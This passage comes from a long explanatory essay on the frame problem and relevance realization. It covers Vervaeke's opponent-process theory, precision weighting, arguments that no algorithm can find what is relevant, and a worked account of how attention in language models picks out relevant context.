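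Their other example is the mutilated chessboard. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. People try one arrangement after another and come to suspect that it can't be done, but they can't prove it. The proof depends on the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which no arrangement of dominoes can cover.

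Treating the colours as relevant turns a huge search into a few lines of reasoning, and it requires no new facts because the colours were visible from the start. This is good evidence that a problem's framing can decide whether anyone can solve it. It is weaker evidence for the 2012 theory, because Gestalt psychologists had explained insight as a reorganization of the problem many decades earlier without appealing to opponent processes.

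Vervaeke and Ferraro report that the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba (1981) told people working on the nine-dot problem to go outside the box, and it barely helped. If the imaginary boundary were the whole difficulty, removing it should have been enough. Weisberg and Alba concluded that there might be no such thing as insight. Vervaeke and Ferraro conclude instead that telling people to be insightful doesn't make them insightful.

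Both could be partly right. Someone who knows that the lines may leave the square still has to choose among countless points outside it, and the solution above uses only two. But the reply from Vervaeke and Ferraro makes the theory hard to test with this problem, because they can explain the hint's failure by saying that it didn't change what people found relevant, and could have explained a success by saying that it did.

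### The link with predictive processing

In 2022 Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke combined the theory with **predictive processing**, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect and uses its errors to correct its expectations. Some errors are more informative than others. *Metacognitive Feelings* gives the example of driving. On a clear day, a mismatch between the road a driver expects and the road she sees probably means that her expectation was wrong. On a foggy night, the mismatch may just be noise, so she should rely more on her memory of the road. According to this account, the brain weights each error by its expected **precision**, which is 1 divided by the variance of the signal.

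In the simplest version of the mathematics,

new estimate = old estimate + w × error

where w is the precision of the signal divided by the combined precision of the signal and the old estimate. Suppose the driver remembers that a bend begins in 100 metres, but it looks more like 60. Her memory has a standard deviation of 10 metres, so its variance is 100 and its precision is 0.01. On a clear day her eyesight has a standard deviation of 5 metres and a precision of 0.04. That makes w equal to 0.8, and her new estimate is 68 metres. In fog, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, w falls to 0.2 and her estimate is 92 metres.

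Precision gives the theory a specific quantity that a brain could adjust to let some information in and keep the rest out. *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain* uses precision to explain how people learn to ignore distractions. A sudden, high-contrast shape attracts attention because strong signals are usually reliable. If the shape is predictable from one trial to the next, people can learn that it carries little information, and it then attracts less attention.

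Vervaeke compares predictive processing to genetics and relevance realization to evolution. Evolution emerges when creatures with genes live in a demanding environment. He argues that, in the same way, a brain that tries to reduce its prediction errors will face the trade-offs, because reducing surprise in one respect tends to increase it in another.

However, reliable information isn't always relevant. The host is right to ignore the ticking of a kitchen clock, which is extremely reliable, but should investigate a faint smell that might be gas, even though it is unreliable. *Memory formation as selection* similarly distinguishes precision, which concerns reliability, from salience, which concerns how much something matters to the system. Vervaeke was aware of the problem. In the Vervaeke Foundation talk, he recalls that his heart sank in 2017 when the philosopher Andy Clark described precision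 weighting as task relevance, because this used relevance to explain relevance.

The improved version relies on "error dynamics", favouring actions and ways of thinking that reduce errors quickly. This would explain why people lose interest both in a ticking clock, which they can already predict, and in static, which they can never predict. It doesn't explain why the host should think about veal, since learning a card game might reduce errors faster, and the reason to think about veal depends on the host wanting to please Granny.

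Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including Vervaeke, acknowledge this gap in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They write that precision weighting and the 2012 theory both presuppose an agent that already has goals. They look for the origin of goals in the way living things maintain themselves, a process they argue is not computational. Active inference is a form of predictive processing in which organisms also act to make their predictions come true. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance.

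### Mechanism or redescription?

There is plenty of evidence for trade-offs of this general kind. For example, people make more mistakes when they have a stronger incentive to answer quickly, and Del Giudice and Crespi note that researchers have found trade-offs between speed and accuracy in many species. But anyone who thinks that minds have limited resources would expect such trade-offs. For berry picking, a rival theory makes a more precise prediction. The ecologist Eric Charnov argued in 1976 that an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole area. In the example above, that means leaving after the third minute, because the fourth would yield only 4 berries and the average is 4.8.

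The 2012 theory differs in claiming that two opposed processes produce the balance. If so, weakening one of them should shift behaviour toward the other. Physiologists can show this for arousal by using atropine to block the parasympathetic nerves' effect on the heart, which speeds it up, or beta blockers to reduce the sympathetic effect, which slows it down. A similar experiment on thinking might weaken inhibition of return and test whether people kept returning to options that had worked before. It would also have to show that they overlooked relevant facts as a result. Vervaeke and his co-authors offer much less direct evidence.

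Comparing different people wouldn't settle the matter either. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that people with more resources can be better at both sides of a trade-off. Someone who processes information quickly may be both faster and more accurate than someone who processes it slowly, even though each would lose accuracy by hurrying.

Precision weighting leads to a more definite prediction about individuals. *Autistic-Like Traits and Positive Schizotypy as Diametric Specializations of the Predictive Mind* starts from the hypothesis that autistic people give sensory input an inflexibly high weight. It argues that people prone to psychosis give it an inflexibly low weight, which could explain why they explore more and see patterns that aren't there. Studies of the autism hypothesis have had mixed results. Even clearly positive results would support only precision weighting, which someone could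 accept while rejecting the three trade-offs.

Vervaeke and Ferraro also suggest that the brain might carry out relevance realization through self-organizing criticality, a pattern in which stable periods alternate with sudden reorganizations. For example, sand falling steadily onto a pile builds a stable cone until the cone is too tall for its base. Then an avalanche widens the base and a new stable shape forms. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite considerable evidence that brain activity follows the same pattern, which might be how a brain switches from one way of seeing a problem to another. But the pattern can't be enough to produce relevance realization, because a sand pile follows it too and nothing is relevant to a sand pile.

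Tempering comes closest of the three trade-offs to being a mechanism, because engineers can program temporal-difference learning and psychologists can measure inhibition of return. Prioritization is closer to a redescription, because a theory of relevance has to explain why a hungry bird pays more attention to seeds. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory into principles for organizing large amounts of information in software, but even a successful program might be one of Dennett's cognitive wheels.

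A more serious problem is that a balance between two processes doesn't determine which facts are selected. Cognitive scope might determine how many particular memories the host keeps alongside the rule about Italian food. But a host who remembered the colour of Granny's cardigan and forgot her remark about veal could have the same balance between compression and particularization as one who remembered the remark and forgot the colour.

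A defender of the theory could reply that feedback works as selection does in evolution, so useful memories survive over many rounds and the others fade. That is plausible for picking berries, where feedback comes every minute. But the host has only one chance to get this dinner right, and won't learn that the remark mattered until Granny pushes her plate away.

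## The argument that no algorithm can realize relevance

Parts of the 2012 theory, such as temporal-difference learning, already run on computers. But in 2024, Vervaeke and Riedl, with Johannes Jaeger and two others, argued that no algorithm could do everything an organism does when it finds what is relevant. They define an algorithm as a finite set of symbols for operations that a universal Turing machine can carry out. A universal Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program an ordinary computer can, so the argument covers all existing software.

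They borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a **small world**, such as chess with its 64 squares and legal moves, someone has fixed the possible facts and actions in advance. In a **large world**, nobody has done this, and most problems are vague until someone decides what they involve. Granny's host plans dinner in a large world, where the evening could depend on the veal, the oven or a neighbour's new drum kit.

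One can set out their argument in five steps:

1. Organisms live in a large world, but an algorithm works in a small one that a programmer has defined.
2. In a large world, nobody can list in advance the features that might turn out to be relevant. These features also have no common property by which a rule could pick them out.
3. An algorithm could look for the relevant features by optimization, which means searching a defined set of options for the best one. But something must first define that set. If another optimization does this, it needs a set of its own, and so on without end.
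4. So no algorithm can do the whole job of realizing relevance.
5. Organisms do realize relevance, so what they do is not wholly algorithmic.

Jaeger and colleagues deny only that an algorithm could capture the whole process of relevance realization. They accept that algorithms can "mimic" or "emulate" it, so a robot that saved its battery from the bomb every time would not prove them wrong. Yet they also call it a "pipe dream" that purely algorithmic systems could think and act like people. That is a much stronger claim, because it holds only if what algorithms leave out makes a large difference to behaviour.

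### Bodies, frames and learning

The first premise conflates a program with its surroundings. Webb's cricket robot had a very simple control system, but it moved around in the same large world that people do. Only the vocabulary a program uses to record its surroundings has to be fixed, and a fixed vocabulary can describe a great deal. For example, 10,000 black or white dots in a 100-by-100 grid can form so many different pictures that their number has more than 3,000 digits, and some of those pictures show things nobody has seen yet.

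Organisms have limited vocabularies too, because their bodies settle much of what can matter to them before they do anything. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a paramecium, a single-celled creature, and a porpoise both live in water but deal with different properties of it. At the paramecium's size, water is like thick syrup, and the paramecium has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly experiences this thickness.

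Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, build a formal theory on this point. They describe the environment as a set of possible states, and a body as a finite "vocabulary" of differences between those states. As natural selection shapes the vocabulary, it begins to isolate a small world relevant to survival. For example, a bacterium whose vocabulary covered only rising sugar, rising toxin, swimming on and turning would never have to rule out the colour of the dish.

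This is their reply to the objection that an algorithm would have to search an impossibly large set of possibilities. The reply is only partial, because even a vocabulary of 30 items allows up to a billion combinations. Evolution may explain why the host can't see ultraviolet light, but it doesn't explain why the host forgot about the veal. The reply still weakens the first premise, because if a fixed vocabulary puts an algorithm in a small world, then organisms start in one too.

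Jaeger and colleagues think a program could not escape its small world by learning. They argue that a learning program still works within a frame that someone supplied, if only implicitly, and that a program which chooses among several frames just has one larger frame. In reinforcement learning, for example, somebody has to specify what counts as a reward.

Whether this is true depends on what "frame" means, but neither of two possible meanings separates organisms from algorithms. The developers of a language model choose how to encode text, how the model learns and what it should predict, but they don't give it a list of the things that can spoil a dinner. If a frame is a list of what might matter, a system that learns from a wide range of data doesn't have one. If a frame is anything settled before learning starts, the system has one, but so does a baby, who didn't choose its eyes or its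 way of learning.

*Realize What Matters* gives a small example of a program finding a relevant connection that nobody had listed for it. The task is to count Dracula's victims using the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings in Bram Stoker's novel. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, and the captain's last log entry mentions a plan to tie his hands to the wheel. The program summarizes what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each one alongside its summaries of all the others. On the second reading, it identifies the corpse as the captain. It also chooses how to organize the deaths it finds. The program identified all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed to account for the deaths on the ship. A defender of the 2024 argument could correctly reply that people had supplied both the question and the documents.

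Jaeger and colleagues offer a better defence, based on evolution. They argue that what an organism can do and what its surroundings offer keep changing each other, so the set of possibilities grows. For instance, when two separate organisms merged to form the first complex cells, they made possible new kinds of behaviour that nobody could have listed in advance, such as an amoeba exploring with its pseudopods.

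But algorithms can be unpredictable too. A researcher's blog review of the 2024 paper cites work by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues showing that strongly open-ended evolution must be undecidable, meaning no general method can work out its future states. The review also describes a computational model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that fits this pattern. So the second premise could be true even if the process is an algorithm.

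The review concludes that life is "hypercomputational", or able to compute things that no Turing machine can. It still calls this computation, but it accepts what Jaeger and colleagues were arguing. *Computation as Organisation* (2026) also broadens the term, counting a system as computing if it maintains structured relations when something disturbs it. By that definition a living cell computes, so the title of the 2024 paper would be false, but we still wouldn't know whether a program on an ordinary computer could have thought of the veal.

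### Where the regress stops

The third premise resembles Dreyfus's regress of contexts, and McCarthy had suggested a way to stop regresses of this kind. *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* discusses a dialogue in which Achilles accepts that A is true and that A implies B, so he concludes B. A tortoise asks what justifies this step, then what justifies the justification, and so on. McCarthy thought Achilles should have added that "the cause of my using it is the way I'm built". Likewise, a computer doesn't need an extra rule to make it follow its rules.

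The evolved selectivity of Webb's cricket answered the charge of circularity, and the same answer works for search spaces. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe a bacterium that swims toward sugar and away from toxins through "evolved habits", and they count this as a basic form of relevance realization. If a built-in habit can end the regress in a bacterium, a built-in or learned habit can presumably end it in a program.

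They could reply that the bacterium's habits come from its ancestors' struggle to survive, while a program's come from a programmer. That difference is real, but it concerns where the habits came from, and the third premise was about whether an algorithm could do the selecting.

Stopping the regress doesn't guarantee a good result, though. The bacterium may find something dangerous at the top of the sugar gradient. The host's habit of thinking first of Granny's favourite foods started the search for a dish without any regress, but still led to osso buco.

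### Gödel's theorems

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics on a complete and consistent set of axioms. Gödel proved in 1931 that this was impossible, because any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, cannot prove some true statements about numbers. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that the large world resists complete formalization when even mathematics does.

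Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that no algorithm can realize relevance. The theorem is about what can be proved from a fixed set of axioms. To apply it to relevance, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that finding what matters consists of proving theorems in one such system, and that the unprovable truths include facts an organism needs. They show neither. They would also have to show that organisms escape the limit, and nothing in the theorem suggests that people can recognize every truth a formal system misses. The comparison illustrates what an incompleteness claim is like, but it doesn't support this one.

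Jaeger and colleagues also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm could fully capture the circular organization of a living thing. Other researchers have since represented Rosen's model in the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions. Jaeger and colleagues accept this, but reply that the simulation only repeats a calculation, whereas a cell physically builds the parts that build it. In their view, the real issue is whether life can be formalized, not whether it can be computed.

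They are right that a simulated cell makes no enzymes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about consciousness, using the philosopher John Searle's remark that simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But some simulations produce the real thing. A computer simulating a pocket calculator gives real sums. So it matters whether finding what is relevant is more like raining or adding. Picking out a useful fact seems closer to adding, because the fact is just as useful to the host whatever found it. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) similarly argues that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

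### The halting problem

A different argument is an attempt to prove a limit mathematically. The **halting problem** is to find a single method that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such method exists. Any proposed method would be wrong about some program, because someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it won't.

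Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, argue that the frame problem in an open environment is as hard as the halting problem. They imagine a finite agent that can observe only part of an environment larger than itself. What happens in that part depends partly on what happens in the rest, so the agent would need a complete theory of things it can't observe to predict what it will observe next. The robots in Dennett's story could have this difficulty if someone in the next room were holding a string tied to the wagon.

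The proof has two halves. In one, Dietrich and Fields assume that the agent can't solve the frame problem, and conclude that it lacks the information to build a method for predicting whether the agent and its environment, treated as a single program, will ever halt. In the other, they assume that the halting problem has no solution, and conclude that the agent can't even deduce whether its own next state will be a halting state.

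This second half doesn't seem to work. Turing's result is about whether a program *ever* stops. Anyone who has a program's full state and its rules can find out whether it stops at the next step by running that step. If the agent lacks any of this information, its problem is ignorance, which Turing's theorem isn't about. The first half also depends on ignorance, because no amount of computing will reveal a string that the robot has no evidence of.

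Dietrich and Fields give a second version based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether that program solves the frame problem. But the theorem implies the same about whether a program sorts lists correctly, yet such programs exist, and computer scientists have proved that particular ones work.

Dietrich and Fields's set-up does support a more modest conclusion, that an agent that can observe only part of a larger world can't guarantee it has foreseen every effect of its actions. This doesn't rule out good approximate methods, because they don't offer a guarantee. Even with the halting problem, a programmer can run a program for an hour and see whether it stops, which settles many cases correctly and leaves the others open. Dietrich and Fields accept that practical solutions to the frame problem work similarly, though they warn that such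 solutions can fail unpredictably. Their proof gives no estimate of how often these failures will happen.

They also apply their result to people, and mention climate change and antibiotic resistance as side effects that people didn't adequately anticipate. Because the result limits every finite agent, it can't support Jaeger and colleagues' claim that organisms do something algorithms can't.

### Goals of one's own

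Jaeger and colleagues also offer a positive account of how organisms find what matters, and it doesn't depend on the regress. It starts with what they call **self-manufacture**, which means that a cell makes the parts it needs to build itself. A cell uses food to make enzymes, which drive the reactions that produce its other parts, including its outer membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which maintains the conditions the enzymes need. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build its own parts in this way.

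A cell that stops rebuilding itself dies. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this gives every organism at least one goal that nobody else set for it, which is to stay alive. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. When both lie in the same direction, which way the bacterium goes matters to its survival. A program has nothing to lose, so nothing is good or bad for it. In their view, algorithms therefore "never even encounter" the problem of relevance.

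Jaeger (2023) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become them. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, whose objectives, training and constraints come from outside the models.

This account combines two claims that are easier to judge separately. The first is that nothing matters *to* a system with no goals of its own, which is plausible and fits Dreyfus's point that relevance depends on something being at stake. The second is that such a system can't pick out what matters for a goal that someone gives it. Suppose the host hires a cook who has never met Granny and hands over a notebook of her remarks. The cook didn't choose the goal of pleasing Granny but could still notice the remark about veal. The cook's own goals, such as getting paid, may explain why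 the cook reads the notebook carefully, but they don't explain how the cook recognizes which remark affects the menu.

The need to stay alive also explains little about everyday human choices, such as what to have for dinner. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) examines attempts to derive an organism's purposes from the way it maintains itself. The simplest version explains purpose in scientific terms, but only by reducing it to keeping the body running. A richer version includes how organisms regulate themselves and develop, but it has trouble remaining a scientific account of causes. Cuciniello also reports an objection from DiFrisco and Gawne, who argue that particular parts, such as neurons or genes, control what an organism does, rather than the organism as a whole. Jaeger and colleagues believe that human goals developed gradually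 from those of bacteria, but they describe the steps only in outline.

### Modelling what is at stake

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take a middle position in *The Problem of Meaning*. They agree that an artificial agent would need something at stake, but they think mathematics can describe how this works. The agent would need its own values and a precarious existence, meaning that it would break down unless it kept itself going. Since it is hard to build a robot with a metabolism, they favour robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, much as a habit does. Such a robot would have habits to maintain, and things could go well or badly for it.

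They propose active inference as the tool, and distinguish two kinds. Two pendulums that fall into step show "mere" active inference, because each behaves as if it were inferring the other's position but neither can do anything about its situation. In "adaptive" active inference, an agent chooses actions according to the future states it expects them to cause. Their example is a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and colleagues, that learned to navigate a chemical gradient.

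Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two objections that critics have raised. The first is that living things change in lasting ways, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, while the systems in these models keep returning to a steady state and lose their history. The second is that an agent actively adjusts its relation to its environment, but the mathematics assumes that agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the framework might also cover systems that never settle into one state and so preserve the effects of their past. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built such models.

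Their position is more convincing than the claim that formal models must fail, because the objections to those models are about particular equations, and someone might find better ones. However, their position concerns where an agent's values come from. A robot built on these principles would have its own reason to protect its battery, but it would still have to notice that the bomb was on the wagon.

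## How a language model selects what is relevant

A language model often has to find one useful fact among thousands of useless ones. Suppose the host gives the notebook of Granny's remarks to a language model instead of a cook and asks it for a dinner menu. The notebook and the request form the model's **context**, the text it can process directly. The remark about veal is on page 40. No programmer has given the model a rule that complaints about butchers are relevant to menus, so it needs another way to connect the two. Most current language models use an operation called **attention**.

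### Attention, step by step

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). It then multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers to get three new vectors. Roughly, the **query** represents what information would be useful to the token, the **key** represents what information the token can provide, and the **value** is the information it passes on.

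Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give the standard formula. In slightly different notation, for a token i and any token j that it can draw on:

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √L

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (the sum of e^score(i, m) over every available token m)

output(i) = the sum over j of weight(i, j) × value of j

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and L is the number of entries in each vector. The second line is the **softmax**, which makes all the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. In a model that generates text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

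In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a model is processing "bank" in the phrase "the river bank". The query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The query and key vectors have four entries, so the model divides their dot products by 2, the square root of 4. In the value vectors, the first number stands for water and the second for money.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
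|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (2, 2) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (3.6, 0.2). On its own, "bank" was as much about money as about water, but now it is almost entirely about water. The score for "river" is 2 higher than the score for "bank", and the exponential makes its weight about seven times as large.

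A model does this many times. Each set of three tables is called a "head", and even a small model can have 28 layers with 16 heads in each. The numbers in a real model rarely have meanings as neat as "water" and "money".

### Where the matches come from

The tables start as random numbers, and nobody writes down what should match what. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge amount of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. If the next word after "the river bank" is "flooded", giving more weight to "river" would have helped the model predict it, so the adjustments tend to raise the score for "river". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens.

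Because queries and keys come from different tables, two tokens can match without being alike. For example, a query from "menu" can match the key of a complaint about a butcher if such matches helped prediction often enough during training. By contrast, MAC/FAC, the analogy program that Shanahan and Baars drew on, could only find cases that resembled the problem.

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) changed the attention weights directly to test whether they affect the answer. Increasing the weight on the relevant passage in 20 heads raised accuracy to 92%, and decreasing it lowered accuracy to 32%.

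A high attention weight doesn't always mean that a token is relevant. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models give extra weight to the beginning and end of a text regardless of what is there. Since a head's weights must add up to 1, a head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first few tokens, which researchers call "attention sinks". In one sample of 4,096 tokens, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context.

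### What this changes for Dennett's robots

R2D1 ran out of time because it had to consider each irrelevant implication before ignoring it. Attention calculates the scores for all the tokens in parallel, and a token that doesn't match gets a weight near zero, so the model needs no further step to ignore it. Shanahan and Baars's proposal required each process to rate its own relevance but didn't explain where the ratings came from. A language model learns to produce such ratings during training.

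Attention still deals with the computational frame problem partly by brute force. For each token it writes, the model scores every token in its context again, including those it then leaves out, and this takes a lot of hardware. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate that one large model with a million tokens of context has to load 15 gigabytes of stored keys and values for every token of its answer.

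Attention can compare against every token in the context because the context is finite and already written. R2D1, the robot in Daniel Dennett's example, was working through the implications of its plan, which never run out. If the context doesn't say that the bomb will leave the room with the wagon, attention can only bring together the facts that the bomb is on the wagon and that the robot is about to pull the wagon, and the rest of the model has to draw the conclusion.

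The notebook may not mention that osso buco is made of veal either, but the model probably learned this in training. Such knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and much of it seems to be in the "feed-forward" layers that come after attention. These layers process one token's vector at a time, and the patterns in the vector determine which units respond. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, cite research that describes the layers' role as "promoting concepts". A vector for "osso buco" can therefore pick up an association with veal without the model searching through stored sentences about food. This resembles the network Chow suggested, in which thinking of one thing activates others.

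Some models also select which weights to use for each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion (about 3%) per token. In most layers, learned scores determine which groups of weights are used. In the first few layers, a fixed formula determines this from the token's identity alone.

### Why long texts dilute attention

Softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, so a great many irrelevant tokens can outweigh a relevant one. Suppose one relevant item has a score that is higher by d than the scores of n distractors (items with no bearing on the answer), which all have the same score. Its weight is

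e^d / (e^d + n)

| Number of distractors | Weight if d = 5 | Weight if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

With a lead of d = 5, e^d is about 148, so the relevant item gets more than half the weight against 100 distractors but not against 10,000. To keep half the weight against n distractors, it needs a lead of ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 distractors, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. Bansal and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the required lead grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

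*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this a steep requirement. The required lead grows slowly, since ten times as many distractors add only 2.3 to it. But a model trained on shorter texts may never have needed the larger lead, and its tables don't change when someone gives it a longer text.

Real distractors also differ in their scores. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the lead in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using the 1–2% of heads that do most to find relevant passages. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than repetitive filler, but only 2 or 3 higher than passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. On average, a token from one of those passages received about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler. In the notebook, forty other remarks about meat could therefore do more harm than a thousand about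 the weather.

Gollapudi and colleagues observed dilution in a small model that they had trained to name the document that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The model's accuracy fell from 96% in the smallest collection to 0.2% in the largest. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the model sometimes failed to name a document that a head had ranked first. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a similar drop in another design that used softmax, from 98% accuracy at 128 tokens to 3.5% at 262,144.

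One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, so the lead grows as the formula requires. With this change and a step that first narrows down the documents, Gollapudi's model got about 20% right in the largest collection, matching a conventional search system built from the same small model. Gao and colleagues tried a cruder fix. They sharpened the softmax by a fixed amount in a model trained without sharpening, and accuracy fell. They think the rest of the model had adapted to the ordinary softmax weights.

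Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can assign weights of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a few high-scoring tokens can then keep all the weight, however long the text gets. But a relevant token with a low score may get no weight.

### Depth, selection and retrieval

A single round of attention can only match what the vectors already contain. At first, the vector for "osso buco" may have nothing in common with a remark about butchers. One layer might combine the two words into the name of a dish, and its feed-forward part might add the association with veal. The query in a later layer could then match the word "veal" on page 40. This example is simplified, but it shows why **depth**, the number of layers, matters. Each layer can use what earlier layers added to find new matches. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*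 points out that more layers also give errors more chances to build up.

**Sparse attention** limits how many tokens each token draws on. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small indexer that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of them. Dropping the rest did not substantially reduce performance. DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the full model's attention, so even a perfect indexer would miss relevant tokens that the full model would have overlooked.

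The indexer still has to score every token. *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds this up with an index like those search engines use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objected that search engines can't determine what to search for. Here, though, the model generates its own queries from the text it is processing. But *AttentionIndex* measures success by how many of the indexer's top choices the faster method recovers, so it can't show whether those choices were good.

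DeepSeek-V4 also merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries before selecting among them, which makes a context of a million tokens practical. It keeps the most recent tokens in full, a rule that people wrote into the design because recent tokens are usually more relevant. An attention head can also give almost no weight to any token, because the weights don't have to add up to 1.

When a collection is too large for any context, developers use **retrieval**, in which a separate search finds passages and adds them to the context. Many search systems turn each document into one vector in advance and compare it with a vector for the question. This has the same weakness as Chow's bookcase, where an order that suits one question may be useless for another. On a test designed to require more flexible comparisons, with about a million tokens of documents, Gollapudi's improved model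 found the right document 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the conventional system. Both rates are low, but reading the documents with the question at hand clearly helped.

Relevance also depends on what else a reader has found. In the Dracula task from *Realize What Matters*, one competing system took notes as it read and dropped the sailors' deaths before it reached the evidence that Dracula was on the ship. The program that rereads every document in light of the others avoided this mistake. On two larger tests, it scored 20 and 8 percentage points higher than the best of nine competing systems.

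### Reasoning in words

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the context, so it produces new queries. A model that has written "check whether she has said anything about veal" can match the remark much more easily than one that has only read "plan a dinner".

Ho, Ahmad and colleagues used this by having models name the sections of a long text they needed at each step, and hiding the other sections until the model named them or returned to the whole text. To work out how long after its founding a company went public, a model could find the founding date in one section and the date of the share sale in another, then subtract with both sections hidden. Across 15 tasks, one model drew on 46% fewer tokens and another on 20% fewer, while their accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. These tasks suited the method, and on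 six others it lost accuracy or used more tokens. Still, without special training, the models could often identify which part of a text they needed.

Bansal and colleagues are more pessimistic. They hid a bug in computer code and an error in a list of bank transactions, then made the surrounding text longer. Writing out intermediate steps helped small Qwen3 models with short texts but hardly at all with long ones. They also prove that, in a single attention layer, the weight an intermediate token gives the relevant item limits how much of that item's information the token can carry. If every step gives the remark about veal a weight of 0.01, writing more steps doesn't recover the information in that remark.

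These findings are compatible. The proof establishes a limit on what a step can carry at a given attention weight, but a well-chosen step can raise that weight by producing a better query. Bansal and colleagues' remedy supports this. They briefly trained the model on the text it was given, changing only the tables that produce queries. One model's average scores on two sets of long-text tasks rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points. The keys and values stayed the same, so much of the earlier shortfall came from queries that failed to find information the model already had.

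### Solved, or inherited from human writers?

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a general dispute over whether language models succeed through human-like abilities or shallow pattern matching. For relevance, the question is whether these models have solved the epistemological frame problem in practice or rely on selections that people made for them.

Shoko Oka comes close to saying that language models have solved the frame problem. The test in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* lists ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, free ice cream, mimosa in bloom and a building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to pick the facts that affect a walk to the library, then change the route when a path closes. Several commercial models scored consistently well, and Oka concludes that some models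 "may be acquiring capacities sufficient" to handle the problem. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) also predicts that learning will solve the problem, but through feedback from acting in an environment.

*Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (Durt, Froese and Fuchs) rejects the idea that language models understand what they write, and emphasizes the patterns in how people use language. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) similarly holds that the way these models handle knowledge "diverges sharply" from the human way.

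Writers leave out almost everything they could mention. A story about a ruined dinner mentions the veal but not the room temperature, and a guidebook mentions a closed road but not the number of windows along it. In each case, the writer judged what mattered. A model that learns to predict such sentences arguably learns the results of those judgments, but it may not be able to judge what matters when no writer has made a similar judgment before.

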